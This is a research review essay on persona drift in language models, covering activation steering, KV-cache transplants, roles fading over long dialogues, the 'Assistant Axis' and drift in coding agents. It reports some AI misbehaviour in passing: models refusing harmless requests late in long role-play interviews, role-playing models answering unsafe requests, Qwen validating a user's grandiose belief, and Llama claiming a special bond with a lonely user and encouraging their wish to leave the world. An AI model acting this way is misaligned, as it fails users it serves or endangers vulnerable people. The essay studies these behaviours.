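Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, report a result that seems to point the other way. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the role of Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and tried to turn her into Priya, an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate. In every run, the user asked why their sourdough starter had died. At each token, a controller measured how far the activations at layer 28 (of 32) were from Priya's average and pushed them toward it at layer 28 or 24.

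By the next token, the push had gone. Sun and colleagues compared the change they forced with the change that followed:

- forced change = activation after the push − activation before it, at one token
- following change = next token's activation before its own push − this token's activation after its push

With Sun and colleagues' main controller, the two were almost the same size (a ratio between 0.98 and 1.00), and the following change pointed almost directly away from Priya. They describe this as a restoring response by the model.

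A simpler explanation is that a push at layer 28 can affect layer 28 of the next token only by changing which word the model picks. Information in this kind of network moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never down. The push therefore alters the cache only in the layers above 28, and those layers can't affect layer 28 of the next token. The change at layer 28 from the pushed token to the next is then the ordinary difference between neighbouring tokens minus the push. If the push is large, this is roughly the push in reverse.

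Their results with a weaker controller fit this reading. Pushes of 4 units gave a ratio of 1.64, as expected if neighbouring tokens normally differ by about 5.2 units at right angles to the push (√(4² + 5.2²) / 4 = 1.64). For a push of 35.5 units, the same difference predicts a ratio of 1.01, and the measured ratio was 0.98. Each token starts again from the cache of the lower layers, which the push never touched, so nothing in the network needs to counteract the new persona.

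A push that doesn't last can still affect the text while it is being applied. In a separate pilot, Sun and colleagues added a fixed push at layer 28 for every token. At one strength, the model still sounded like the nurse. When the strength was doubled, it wrote fluently in something like Priya's voice ("totally stoked"), and when the strength was doubled again, it repeated single words. The pattern was the same for three target personas, though with only one sample at each setting.

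By contrast, even the strongest controlled pushes left much of the nurse character intact, and the model still wrote lines such as "I'm a nurse, not a baker". When Sun and colleagues let the model attend only to the last token it had written, some of Priya's phrases appeared, but the text broke into repetitive fragments. The earlier context seems to have maintained the nurse character as well as the text's coherence.

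### Transplanting the cache

Sun and colleagues then changed the cache itself. They ran the model as Priya and saved the keys and values at every step. Then they ran it as the nurse and, after each step, overwrote the cached keys and values with the saved ones, either in every layer or in one band of layers. They counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "bootcamp" and "i'm so sorry", and measured the share of distinct words in each reply, which falls when the text repeats itself.

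| Layers replaced | Priya phrases per 100 words | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 |

Replacing layers 9 to 20 transferred the persona with the least damage to the text. For comparison, the model scored 17.5 and 0.85 over its first 40 words when it simply played Priya. Replacing only layers 9 to 12 had almost no effect (0.5 phrases per 100 words), while replacing only layers 13 to 16 or only layers 17 to 20 had some effect (5.6 and 6.2).

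The phrase count is a crude measure of character. Most of the phrases are hesitations and apologies, so damaged text can score as Priya's. When Sun and colleagues replaced every layer, some replies kept repeating "three months", which is one of the counted phrases, so the highest score is probably inflated. They also tested only one pair of personas, whose activations were more than twice as far apart as those of a typical pair, and only ten replies of up to 50 tokens per condition. In a few longer runs, Priya's phrases continued for 150 tokens, but the replacement continued too, so these runs don't show whether the persona would have lasted without it.

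Another problem is that the transplanted cache came from a run in which the model had written Priya's words. The nurse run may have sounded like Priya because the model was, in effect, reading a different text. To control for this, Sun and colleagues computed both caches over the same generated tokens, so that only the system prompts differed, and replaced the nurse's entries with the ones computed under Priya's prompt. They then measured how much closer the layer 28 activations were to Priya's average than to the nurse's.

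Replacing layers 9 to 20 lowered this measure to +3.60, from +3.83 in the original experiment. It fell more when the late layers were replaced (from +4.09 to +2.42) or all of them were (from +3.96 to +2.83), but it still favored Priya. The role in the system prompt therefore affects what the network stores for later words, even when those words are identical, and the stored difference affects later activations.

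This fits with Beckmann and Butlin's result. A push in a late layer at one token leaves almost nothing for later tokens to read in the layers below, whereas the network rereads stored activations in the middle layers at every step. But the comparison rests on two models, and the methods differed. Beckmann and Butlin edited the assistant's past words once, while Sun and colleagues repeatedly replaced a whole run's entries.

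### Can the same words carry different information?

Other experiments support the idea that a model can represent identical text differently depending on what came before it. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two messages about a couple's anniversary party that differed only in one word, which indicated whether the marriage had been going well or badly. While the model processed the sentence about the party, which was the same in both messages, its late layers represented more happiness in the version with the good marriage. The difference peaked early in that sentence but was still pronounced just before the reply, when the model was presumably preparing a celebratory or sympathetic response.

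In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test of cache editing. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model toward a concept, such as love or death, while it processed a fixed exchange. They then switched the steering off and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Any effect on the answer had to come through the cache, because the text was the same with or without steering and the steering was now off.

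Asked without further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% with steering and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how cached information could reach later tokens, the probabilities were 39.9% with steering and 0.8% without. With the most favourable prompt, the model could often pick the concept from a list of nine. It was right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Random noise of the same size as the steering had almost no effect on the yes-or-no answer.

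Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar effect in two larger models, although the explanatory document made one of them less accurate. Their steering vectors represented topics, not characters, so the study replicates the mechanism but doesn't test a change of persona. It also shows that stored information can have little effect on the answer until the prompt makes it relevant.

The cache can affect whether a model accepts words as its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. If the researchers added the concept of bread to its activations while it processed the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word and to invent a reason. Adding the concept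 after the reply did not have this effect. A model that notices an out-of-character line may therefore be comparing the line with what it had stored in the cache beforehand, as well as with the earlier text.

### Steering that stays in the cache

If stored activations carry a character forward, then steering a model while it writes should leave traces that affect later tokens. Kang and colleagues (2026), cited by Sun and colleagues, call this cache contamination and say it is one reason steering can go wrong in long dialogues. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) also warn that pushes applied at every token can build up across layers and tokens. This is consistent with the disappearing pushes at layer 28, because a push near the top changes the stored entries of only a few layers, while a push in a middle layer changes those of many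 layers above it.

To avoid the build-up, Belitsky and colleagues edit the cache once, at a single position at the end of the prompt, and then let the model write normally. They used this to make small models reason step by step. It raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 74% to 79% on one set of science questions, where ordinary steering made no difference, but slightly lowered it on a set of maths problems. The result shows that changing one stored position can affect a whole reply, although the edit changed a reasoning style rather than a persona.

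Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, changed models' personalities without putting a description in the conversation. They ran a description such as "extraverted" through the model, kept the resulting keys and values, and attached them at a few layers. They scored each method by how far the intended trait moved on a questionnaire, minus the average movement of the other traits. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the stored keys and values scored 0.78, a visible prompt 0.65 and ordinary steering 0.19. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the prompt did best, with 0.36 against 0.27 for the stored keys and values. In Llama's open-ended writing, all three methods moved the other traits more than the intended one.

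Contamination also means that switching off steering may not restore a model's previous character. Rebuilding the cache from the transcript would remove the traces in the stored activations, but the words written under steering would remain. Comparing the model's answers before and after the rebuild would directly measure how much of a persona persists through each route.

The nearest evidence so far concerns staying on topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain something while steering it toward an unrelated subject. In 3.8% of replies, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer, although the steering was still on. The text alone could prompt this correction, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself more often,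 7% to 13.5% of the time.

Staying on topic afterwards was harder to explain. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length, its answers improved only about half as much as they did after it corrected itself. The other half could come from something in the model's internal state. It could also come from the text, since a reply that contains a mistake and a correction may be better evidence that the writer intends to stick to the question than a reply that was on topic from the start.

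## Do assigned roles fade over long conversations?

In most of the experiments that have tested this, assigned roles fade over long conversations. They fade even though nothing about the role is deleted, since the system prompt stays in the context throughout, along with the keys and values the network stored for it. The fading also conflicts with the inference account, on which each reply in character is further evidence for the role and should make it more secure.

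### Eight rounds between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, one prompt might require every reply to be in French, while the other asked for lots of joy. To test the French speaker at a given round, they returned to that point in the transcript, replaced the partner's message with a test question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and generated a new answer. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French. They never added the test question or its answer to the conversation, so the measurement could not disturb the role.

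Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts of this kind and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs. In LLaMA2-chat-70B, adherence to the system prompt fell gradually over the eight rounds. They also found drift in GPT-3.5.

The model also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. Li and colleagues measured this by asking the model the partner's test question and scoring the answer with the partner's program. For example, a model told to speak French, with a partner told to be joyful, would be asked to describe its most disappointing experience, and a cheerful answer would count as following the partner's instruction. These scores rose over the conversation. This fits the inference account, in which text from another writer can push a character steadily in one direction. But the partner's instruction does not seem to explain the whole decline.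 Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner had no system prompt, and they ruled out the partner's instruction as the cause.

*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports similar imitation in Gemma 2 27B, which took on the personality of simulated users without being told to. Over 2,940 conversations, the model's activations along directions for personality traits differed by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations between users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic.

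In another version of their paper, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li and colleagues call the effect persona drift. But only one of their five categories of system prompt concerns the chatbot's character. The others set a language, an answer format, a fact to remember or a way of answering multiple-choice questions. A chatbot can stop writing in French without changing character, so the study is better evidence about instructions in general than about characters.

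### Does the model stop attending to its role?

Li and colleagues suggest that the system prompt loses influence because it receives less attention. They measured the share of attention that a new token t pays to the prompt,

π(t) = Σ αₜᵢ, summed over the tokens i in the system prompt,

where αₜᵢ is the attention weight on token i. If the network spread its attention evenly, this share would shrink smoothly as the text grew. A 50-token prompt would get 10% of the attention after 500 tokens and 2.5% after 2,000, whoever had written them. Instead, the share stayed nearly flat while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next.

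They explain this pattern with a geometric argument about cones. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every positively weighted sum of its members. Attention produces such sums because its weights are never negative. Suppose the vectors for the system prompt lie in a narrow cone, and the matrices that process them keep them inside it. Then whatever attention computes from them also lies in the cone, and so do the tokens the model then writes. A user's tokens can point in other directions, so the smallest cone that holds the whole conversation can widen with each user message.

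Li and colleagues treat the original cone's share of the widened one as a stand-in for the share of attention. If the cone grows from d₁ to d₂ dimensions, its share shrinks roughly as

ε^(d₂ − d₁),

where ε is a small number that describes how far vectors may stray from the cone. With ε = 0.1, three new dimensions would reduce the share to about a thousandth.

The proof leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward part of each layer, and real networks need not keep vectors inside a cone. Li and colleagues also prove that randomly chosen user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to fill the whole space once there are slightly more than four times as many tokens as dimensions. The 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times what Llama 2's context can hold. The cone could still widen considerably in a shorter conversation, but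 this result can't be used to work out how much.

The measurements don't establish a cause either. Li and colleagues tracked attention in 12 conversations, using a single attention head of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the adherence scores came from the 70-billion-parameter version. Attention and adherence both fell over the rounds, but other things also change as a conversation gets longer, and Li and colleagues describe the finding as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. They also found that forcing the model to attend more to the system prompt improved adherence. More attention can therefore strengthen an instruction, but it would probably do so whatever had weakened the instruction.

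A model can also stay in its role while attending little to the system prompt. The cache experiments with Nurse Reyes showed that a role affects what the network stores for later words, so a model can pick up the role from its own earlier replies.

If attention is the main cause of drift, a model playing a captain should stay in character through one very long reply but gradually lose the role when the same number of tokens is spread over forty exchanges. Li and colleagues' protocol can't test this prediction because it measures adherence to the role only between turns.

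### A hundred rounds with a scripted user

When two chatbots talk, it is hard to separate the effects of the conversation's length from the effects of what the partner says. To do so, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, replaced the partner with a fixed list of user messages. They also extended the conversations to more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats.

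They tested seven models: two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and also responded as the default assistant, with no assigned role. In the interview-style dialogues, the user asked about the character's life and tastes, such as a favourite book. In the task dialogues, the user made requests taken from real conversations, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon.

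They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no rounds to the full length, and added a test question after each cut. As in Li and colleagues' method, the test questions never entered the main conversation. A judge model also rated every reply in the dialogues on a five-point scale for the character's knowledge, its style, and whether it stayed in character. One of the researchers rated 250 items by hand, and these ratings agreed substantially with the judge's (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

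All three ratings declined over the conversation, and declined faster in the task dialogues. In a personality interview, the models' scores on five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, also moved away from the character's known profile and toward the default assistant's, again mostly in the task dialogues.

The models' wording also became more like the default assistant's. With no preceding conversation, Gemini's replies as Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, tended to contain "magnificent", while its replies without a role tended to contain "as an AI". Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for such patterns in every model and role. As the dialogues went on, the role's patterns became rarer and the default assistant's became more common. By the last round, the number of patterns that distinguished replies in a role from replies without one had fallen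 by 41%. The roles seem to have faded toward the default assistant, rather than into incoherence or other characters.

The system prompt was still in the context, so running out of space doesn't explain this. The longest dialogues were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens long and filled 9% to 73% of the context window, depending on the model.

The test questions also included safe and unsafe requests. Models playing a role initially answered more of the unsafe requests than the default assistant did, but they refused more as the dialogues grew longer, approaching the default assistant's rate. Fading can therefore restore some safety when a role has made a model less safe. It would be harmful for a tutor whose role is to ask probing questions, since the tutor might start giving the answers.

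In some cases, however, the interview-style dialogues seem to have produced a more cautious version of the assistant instead of returning the model to its default. Models playing a role refused more harmless requests than the default assistant from the beginning, and this tendency grew in the interviews. Gemma as Mary Sibley, a witch from a television drama, vividly described a massacre for a TV show at the start, but refused to help stage one after 102 rounds of questions about the character. In the same kind of dialogue, Gemma as Lestat refused to say what kind of drug crack is and called itself "a safe and helpful AI assistant", though it answered the question after a task dialogue of the same length.

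Long conversations also affect the default assistant. On general requests after a task dialogue, answer quality rose at first and then fell, whether or not the model had been assigned a role. Some of the late decline in the task dialogues may therefore be a general problem with long, varied conversations and have little to do with the role.

### Why tasks wear a role down faster

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing text dilutes the role description until the model's strong prior for its usual behaviour outweighs it. This is close to the attention account. But the content of the conversation must matter as well, because the difference between interviews and tasks remained when they controlled for the number of tokens. Dilution alone should weaken a role equally in any two dialogues with the same number of tokens.

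The inference account can explain why. A request for a shortbread recipe is much more typical of a chat with an assistant than of a conversation with Gaston. Suppose, for illustration, that each such request is twice as likely if the other speaker is the default assistant. Each request then halves the odds in favour of Gaston. If the system prompt had set those odds at a million to one, 20 requests would bring them down to about even. In-character replies would raise the odds again, but a recipe gives the model less opportunity to show Gaston's manner than an answer about his favourite book. Interview questions and boastful answers both raise the odds in favour of Gaston.

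But the roles also faded in the interviews, where nearly all the text should have supported them. On test questions about the character's own background or expertise, performance fell by about the same amount after both kinds of dialogue. An ideal predictor would not lose a well-supported role. Small errors could be accumulating, or the models may give too little weight to older text.

Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting the model's earlier replies in a task dialogue to be fully in character, keeping their length the same, and then repeating the tests. If the role still faded, the cause would be dilution or the user's messages. If it held, the original replies must have been losing the character gradually, with each weak reply weakening the next.

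The partner's effect also appears in a much larger set of simulated conversations. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) generated 45,000 dialogues between a "client" with an invented persona and a "responder" who gives advice or support. It converted each client's side of a conversation into an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and measured the distance between embeddings for clients with the same persona. The average distance was 0.09 when GPT-4o-mini played both parts, and 0.34 when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced it as the responder. The second figure is not far below the distance of about 0.5 between different personas. The client's model and the way of assigning personas stayed the same, so the responder strongly affected how consistently the client expressed its persona.

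Some of this influence may come from confusion about who said what, since a carelessly assembled transcript can blur which lines are the model's own and which are its partner's. When Luo and Laban labelled the lines from each speaker's point of view, persona drift fell in all three models they tested, and human checkers no longer found clients echoing their partners.

### Measuring drift with embeddings

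To measure drift, Luo and Laban adapted Li and colleagues' test questions. Before the conversation starts, they ask the client about its concerns, emotions and motives and keep the answers. After turn t, they ask the same questions again. For a question d, the drift is

drift(d, t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)),

where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E converts an answer into an embedding. A cosine similarity of 0.85, for example, gives a drift of 0.15.

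The score takes little computation and works for invented characters, who have no published profile to compare with. But it counts every change in meaning as drift. A client who arrives anxious about a pension and leaves reassured will describe her emotions differently, although she is the same person and the conversation has gone well. The score also doesn't show what a character is drifting toward. A client who starts to sound like a chatbot could get the same score as one who starts to sound like her adviser.

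It also takes the first answer as the standard, so it measures stability rather than accuracy. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes the same weakness in its own method, which compares later behaviour with the start of the conversation. A model that plays the role wrongly at the start gets a perfect score if it keeps playing it the same way. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the models with known profiles of famous characters, but no such profile exists for a tutor or companion that a company has just invented.

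A questionnaire and ratings of ordinary replies could also give different results for the same conversation. Questions about the model's character may draw its attention back to the role description, while ratings of ordinary replies measure how it behaves when the conversation is about something else. A model playing a sarcastic companion might still describe itself as sarcastic long after it has stopped making sarcastic remarks. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, though, the results of the personality interview and the ratings of ordinary replies moved in the same direction.

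### Does the fading level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles around a stable level, which they call an equilibrium, rather than continuing to grow as a conversation goes on.

In one study, researchers measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model given the same goal and conversation. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal and a personality. Over about eight turns, the divergence fluctuated but did not rise steadily in any of the three open models, two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen 2.

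To find out whether something was pulling the models back, Dongre and colleagues compared the divergence at each turn with the change that followed:

change in D = a + b × D + noise.

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a fall. The expected change is zero at the equilibrium, D\* = −a/b. Every fitted value of b was negative, which the researchers took as evidence of a restoring force.

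The slopes don't support this conclusion very well. Rearranging the equation gives the expected distance from equilibrium at the next turn:

next distance = (1 + b) × current distance.

A gentle restoring force would put b between −1 and 0, so part of the distance would carry over from each turn to the next. If b is −1, nothing carries over, and the divergence at one turn gives no information about the next. For example, the roll of a die after a six is 2.5 lower on average, but nothing is pulling the die back to its mean.

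| Model | Goal reminders | b | Share carried over (1 + b) | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the slopes are almost exactly what unrelated random numbers would produce. For the smaller Llama with goal reminders, the fitted equation has no stable equilibrium, since each deviation would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction. These estimates are probably very noisy because each conversation has only about eight turns. The reminders slightly raised the larger model's estimated equilibrium, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

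The lack of a rising trend is still evidence against runaway drift, at least over eight turns. But the divergence was flat from the start, so there may have been no drift to level off. A flat divergence also doesn't show that the models played their parts well, and a judge model gave the simulated customers an average of only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for staying true to their profile and goal. The method compares each model with GPT-4.1, so it would miss any drift the two shared.

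Drift can also level off when a role has disappeared, because a role that fades toward the default assistant can't fade any further once the model gets there. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results look like this kind of bounded drift, which would still leave a user who wanted Lestat without the character.

### Which roles and models fade most

Mild roles seem to fade less than intense ones. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* left out low-intensity and default personas because earlier work had found little drift in them. This makes sense if roles fade toward the default assistant, because a mild role starts closer to it. Results for the flamboyant characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study may therefore overstate how much a polite bank adviser would change.

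The evidence on model size is less consistent. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models lost less of their role between the first and last rounds, although the loss was still significant in the largest. But *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024) found that larger models drifted more in multi-turn conversations on personal themes, and that assigning a persona did not necessarily help.

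The two studies may not have measured the same ability. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored models against famous characters, about whom larger models have probably learned more. *Examining Identity Drift* tested whether models keep a consistent identity, which they can fail to do even when they have no assigned role. Its conversations were also between two models, so larger models might have seemed less stable because they responded more to their partner's messages. Neither study shows whether current models behave this way, since even Gemini 2.5 Flash is several generations old.

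## When does the default assistant become a different character?

Models assigned a role tend to drift toward the default assistant. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic grew less hostile over 100 turns, and models told to be cold grew warmer. Both moved closer to how the same model behaved at the same turn without a persona. But models can also drift away from the default assistant in some conversations, even when nobody has asked for another character.

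### Four kinds of conversation

*The Assistant Axis* compared conversations on different subjects. Lu and colleagues had each of the three open models they had mapped talk with simulated users about coding, writing, the nature of AI, or emotional problems that people might take to a therapist. For each subject they invented five users with short backgrounds, and another model proposed 20 topics per user. This gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long.

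The models had no system prompt, so no instructions assigned them a persona other than the default assistant. Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the users, so the results are less likely to come from the habits of one simulated user. A person also read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. For each turn, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activations over its reply and measured where the average fell along the Assistant Axis.

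Coding and writing conversations moved the models slightly but kept them within the assistant's usual range. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved them toward the role-playing end of the axis, and they finished much further from the assistant. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users.

Lu and colleagues also grouped the users' messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the most and least assistant-like replies. Requests for a checklist, technical questions, edits to a draft and practical how-to questions kept the models near the assistant. Four kinds of message moved them away:

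- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- asking it to describe what an experience feels like from the inside
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- confiding something painful

The specific request can matter more than the general subject. Asking the model to make a draft less "buzzwordy" kept it close to the assistant persona, while asking it to make a piece "rougher, more ironic" moved it away, though both requests could come up in the same writing session.

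A lower position on the axis doesn't always mean a new character is speaking. Some of the movement probably occurs because the assistant is doing a different task, just as a doctor speaks differently to a frightened patient than to a colleague.

### Does the character move by its own momentum?

A model's average position on the axis can fall turn after turn, but the fall seems to depend more on the user's messages than on momentum from the model's own replies. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings and used them in two regressions, one to predict the model's position in its next reply and the other to predict how far that position had changed since its previous reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in the change.

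Two simple models help to show what these figures mean. In one, each message pushes the character a step from wherever it already was:

positionₜ = positionₜ₋₁ + push(messageₜ) + noise.

In the other, each message sets the position afresh:

positionₜ = level(messageₜ) + noise.

If the effects of successive messages added up, the latest message should predict the change in the persona's position fairly well and the position itself less well, because the position would also depend on every earlier message. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicted the position better than the change, which is evidence against this kind of accumulation.

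It may still seem odd that a message could predict the position so well and the change so badly. But if each message sets the position afresh, the change also depends on the previous message, which the regression did not include. Let R be the share of the variation in position that the latest message explains, and ρ the correlation between the levels set by consecutive messages. If the noise is independent from turn to turn, the share of the change that the latest message explains is

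R(1 − ρ)² / [2(1 − Rρ)].

With R = 0.65 and unrelated messages (ρ = 0), this is about 33%. It is lower if consecutive messages resemble each other, as they usually do when a user stays on one subject. At ρ = 0.55 it is 10%, the figure Lu and colleagues measured. A model whose character had no momentum could therefore produce both of their results.

The regressions don't rule out momentum completely, because neither used the model's previous position as a predictor alongside the message. The messages also came from all four kinds of conversation, and an embedding easily separates a question about code from a painful confession. Much of the 53% to 77% could therefore reflect the topic of the whole conversation rather than anything specific to the latest message.

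Lu and colleagues also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. In one of their conversations, a user told Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first, the user pressed harder, and Qwen's next replies gave the user more to build on. By the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen was answering, "You're touching the edges of something real." A conversation like this can keep moving in the same direction even if the network has no tendency to do so on its own, because each side's words shape what the other writes next.

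Another conversation moved in the opposite direction, back toward the assistant. The user's first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which put its replies far from the assistant. Questions about the character's background moved it further away, while requests for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, brought it back. After enough of these requests, Qwen was within the assistant's range again, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. If the broker character had strong momentum, Qwen would not have returned so easily, but the character still had some influence, since Qwen complied in the other half.

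A better test would be to end many different conversations with the same message and compare the replies. If only the latest message affects the character, the character should be the same in every reply.

### Is it dangerous for a model to leave the assistant?

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts how it behaves later. They had each model answer a harmless question in a role from their map, recorded its position, and then asked it a harmful question. They followed each of 2,750 such openings with 440 different harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant on the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the models gave harmful answers.

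Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended on the role. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant. Moving away from the assistant seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not inevitable, which is consistent with a correlation of this size.

In this experiment, a prompt moved the models away from the assistant. A model that drifts to the same position over a long conversation may behave differently, and the evidence on that comes from a few case studies in which a person or another model played the user. In one, Llama first told a lonely user that its goal was to provide assistance. As its position moved steadily away from the assistant, it claimed a special bond with the user ("I've never interacted with anyone like you before") and eventually encouraged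 the user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while limiting how far the activations could move, Llama suggested that the user also talk to other people.

The replay suggests that the position contributed to the harmful replies. But Lu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how often ordinary conversations lead to such replies.

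### Taking on the user's manner

A model can also change because it imitates the person it is talking to, as Gemma 2 27B did in *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*. Gemma's activations showed a statistically significant difference between two user styles on 54% to 94% of conversation topics, depending on which two styles the study compared.

For neutral users, who had no assigned personality, the topic category alone explained 53% to 64% of the variation in the model's position among trait directions. Creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message explained a similar share of variation, which adds to the suspicion that their regression was partly detecting the subject of the conversation. Features of the text and ratings by a separate judge model also varied with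 the activations, so readers could presumably notice the change.

On the inference account, we should expect a model that learned from human dialogue to mirror its user's tone, because people often match each other's tone. Whether this makes the assistant a different character depends on how much changes. An assistant that jokes with an ironic user but gives the same advice has changed only its manner, not its values. The risk is greater when the user is frightened, angry or convinced they have made a great discovery, because a reply that matches the user's mood can intensify it.

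### What happens in long coding sessions?

The coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis* were short chats, but programmers now also use coding agents, models that read files, run commands and edit code for hours at a time. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of this kind from 29 volunteers. Most involved software work, and the longest had 2,484 user turns.

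To measure the persona without disturbing the session, the researchers copied the session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it. The main set had five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the answer sounded fully like the default assistant. For example, an answer that disclaimed any preference scored 3, while one that chose Python and praised it scored 0.

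A long context might change a model's answers whatever it contains. As a control, Ding and colleagues replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length, divided into the same number of turns, and asked the same questions. They defined

drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

In a comparison of 23 models at up to 12 points in a single Claude session with 1,242 user turns, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points.

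| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither a model's developer nor reasoning training predicted the size of the effect. Opus 4.1 hardly drifted, although the other Claude models in the comparison did, and Ding and colleagues consider it the exception that most needs explaining. It may have drifted little because its score had little room to fall. It scored only 0.88 after the filler, so it was already talking freely about its tastes. Llama is a better example of stability because it scored high in both conditions.

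The change was also fairly narrow. Among six models that drifted, answers about the model's name or whether it was a person moved by 0.09 points on average, compared with 0.63 for questions about its relationship with the user. Answers to factual questions, such as the capital of France, did not drift in 21 of the 22 models tested. The models still described themselves as AI systems, but they talked more readily about preferences and feelings. On this scale, the true assistant denies having any. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model that says it likes Python has become a different character or is just less formal.

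### A switch more than a slide

When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the effect was already present at the first measuring point, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards, so it didn't build up over the session in the way the word "drift" implies. A closer look at the beginning of one session showed that some models changed almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

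Coding agents summarise the earlier part of a session when the context fills up, but this did not remove the drift. Over 169 such summaries, the average drift changed by only −0.03 points. Drift also depended little on the session's order or subject, since shuffling the real session or substituting an unrelated one changed it by no more than 0.02 points.

These results suggest that the model responds to the kind of text it is reading. A few pages of a coding session may be enough to establish what sort of document it is and how its speakers talk, after which further pages add little evidence. A summary written in the same session or a shuffled copy would preserve those cues.

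The design is also close to the direct test of momentum, because the last message is always the same and only the history varies. History clearly mattered for most of the 23 models, so the latest message alone doesn't determine the character. But if the character had momentum, it should have moved further in longer sessions, and it didn't.

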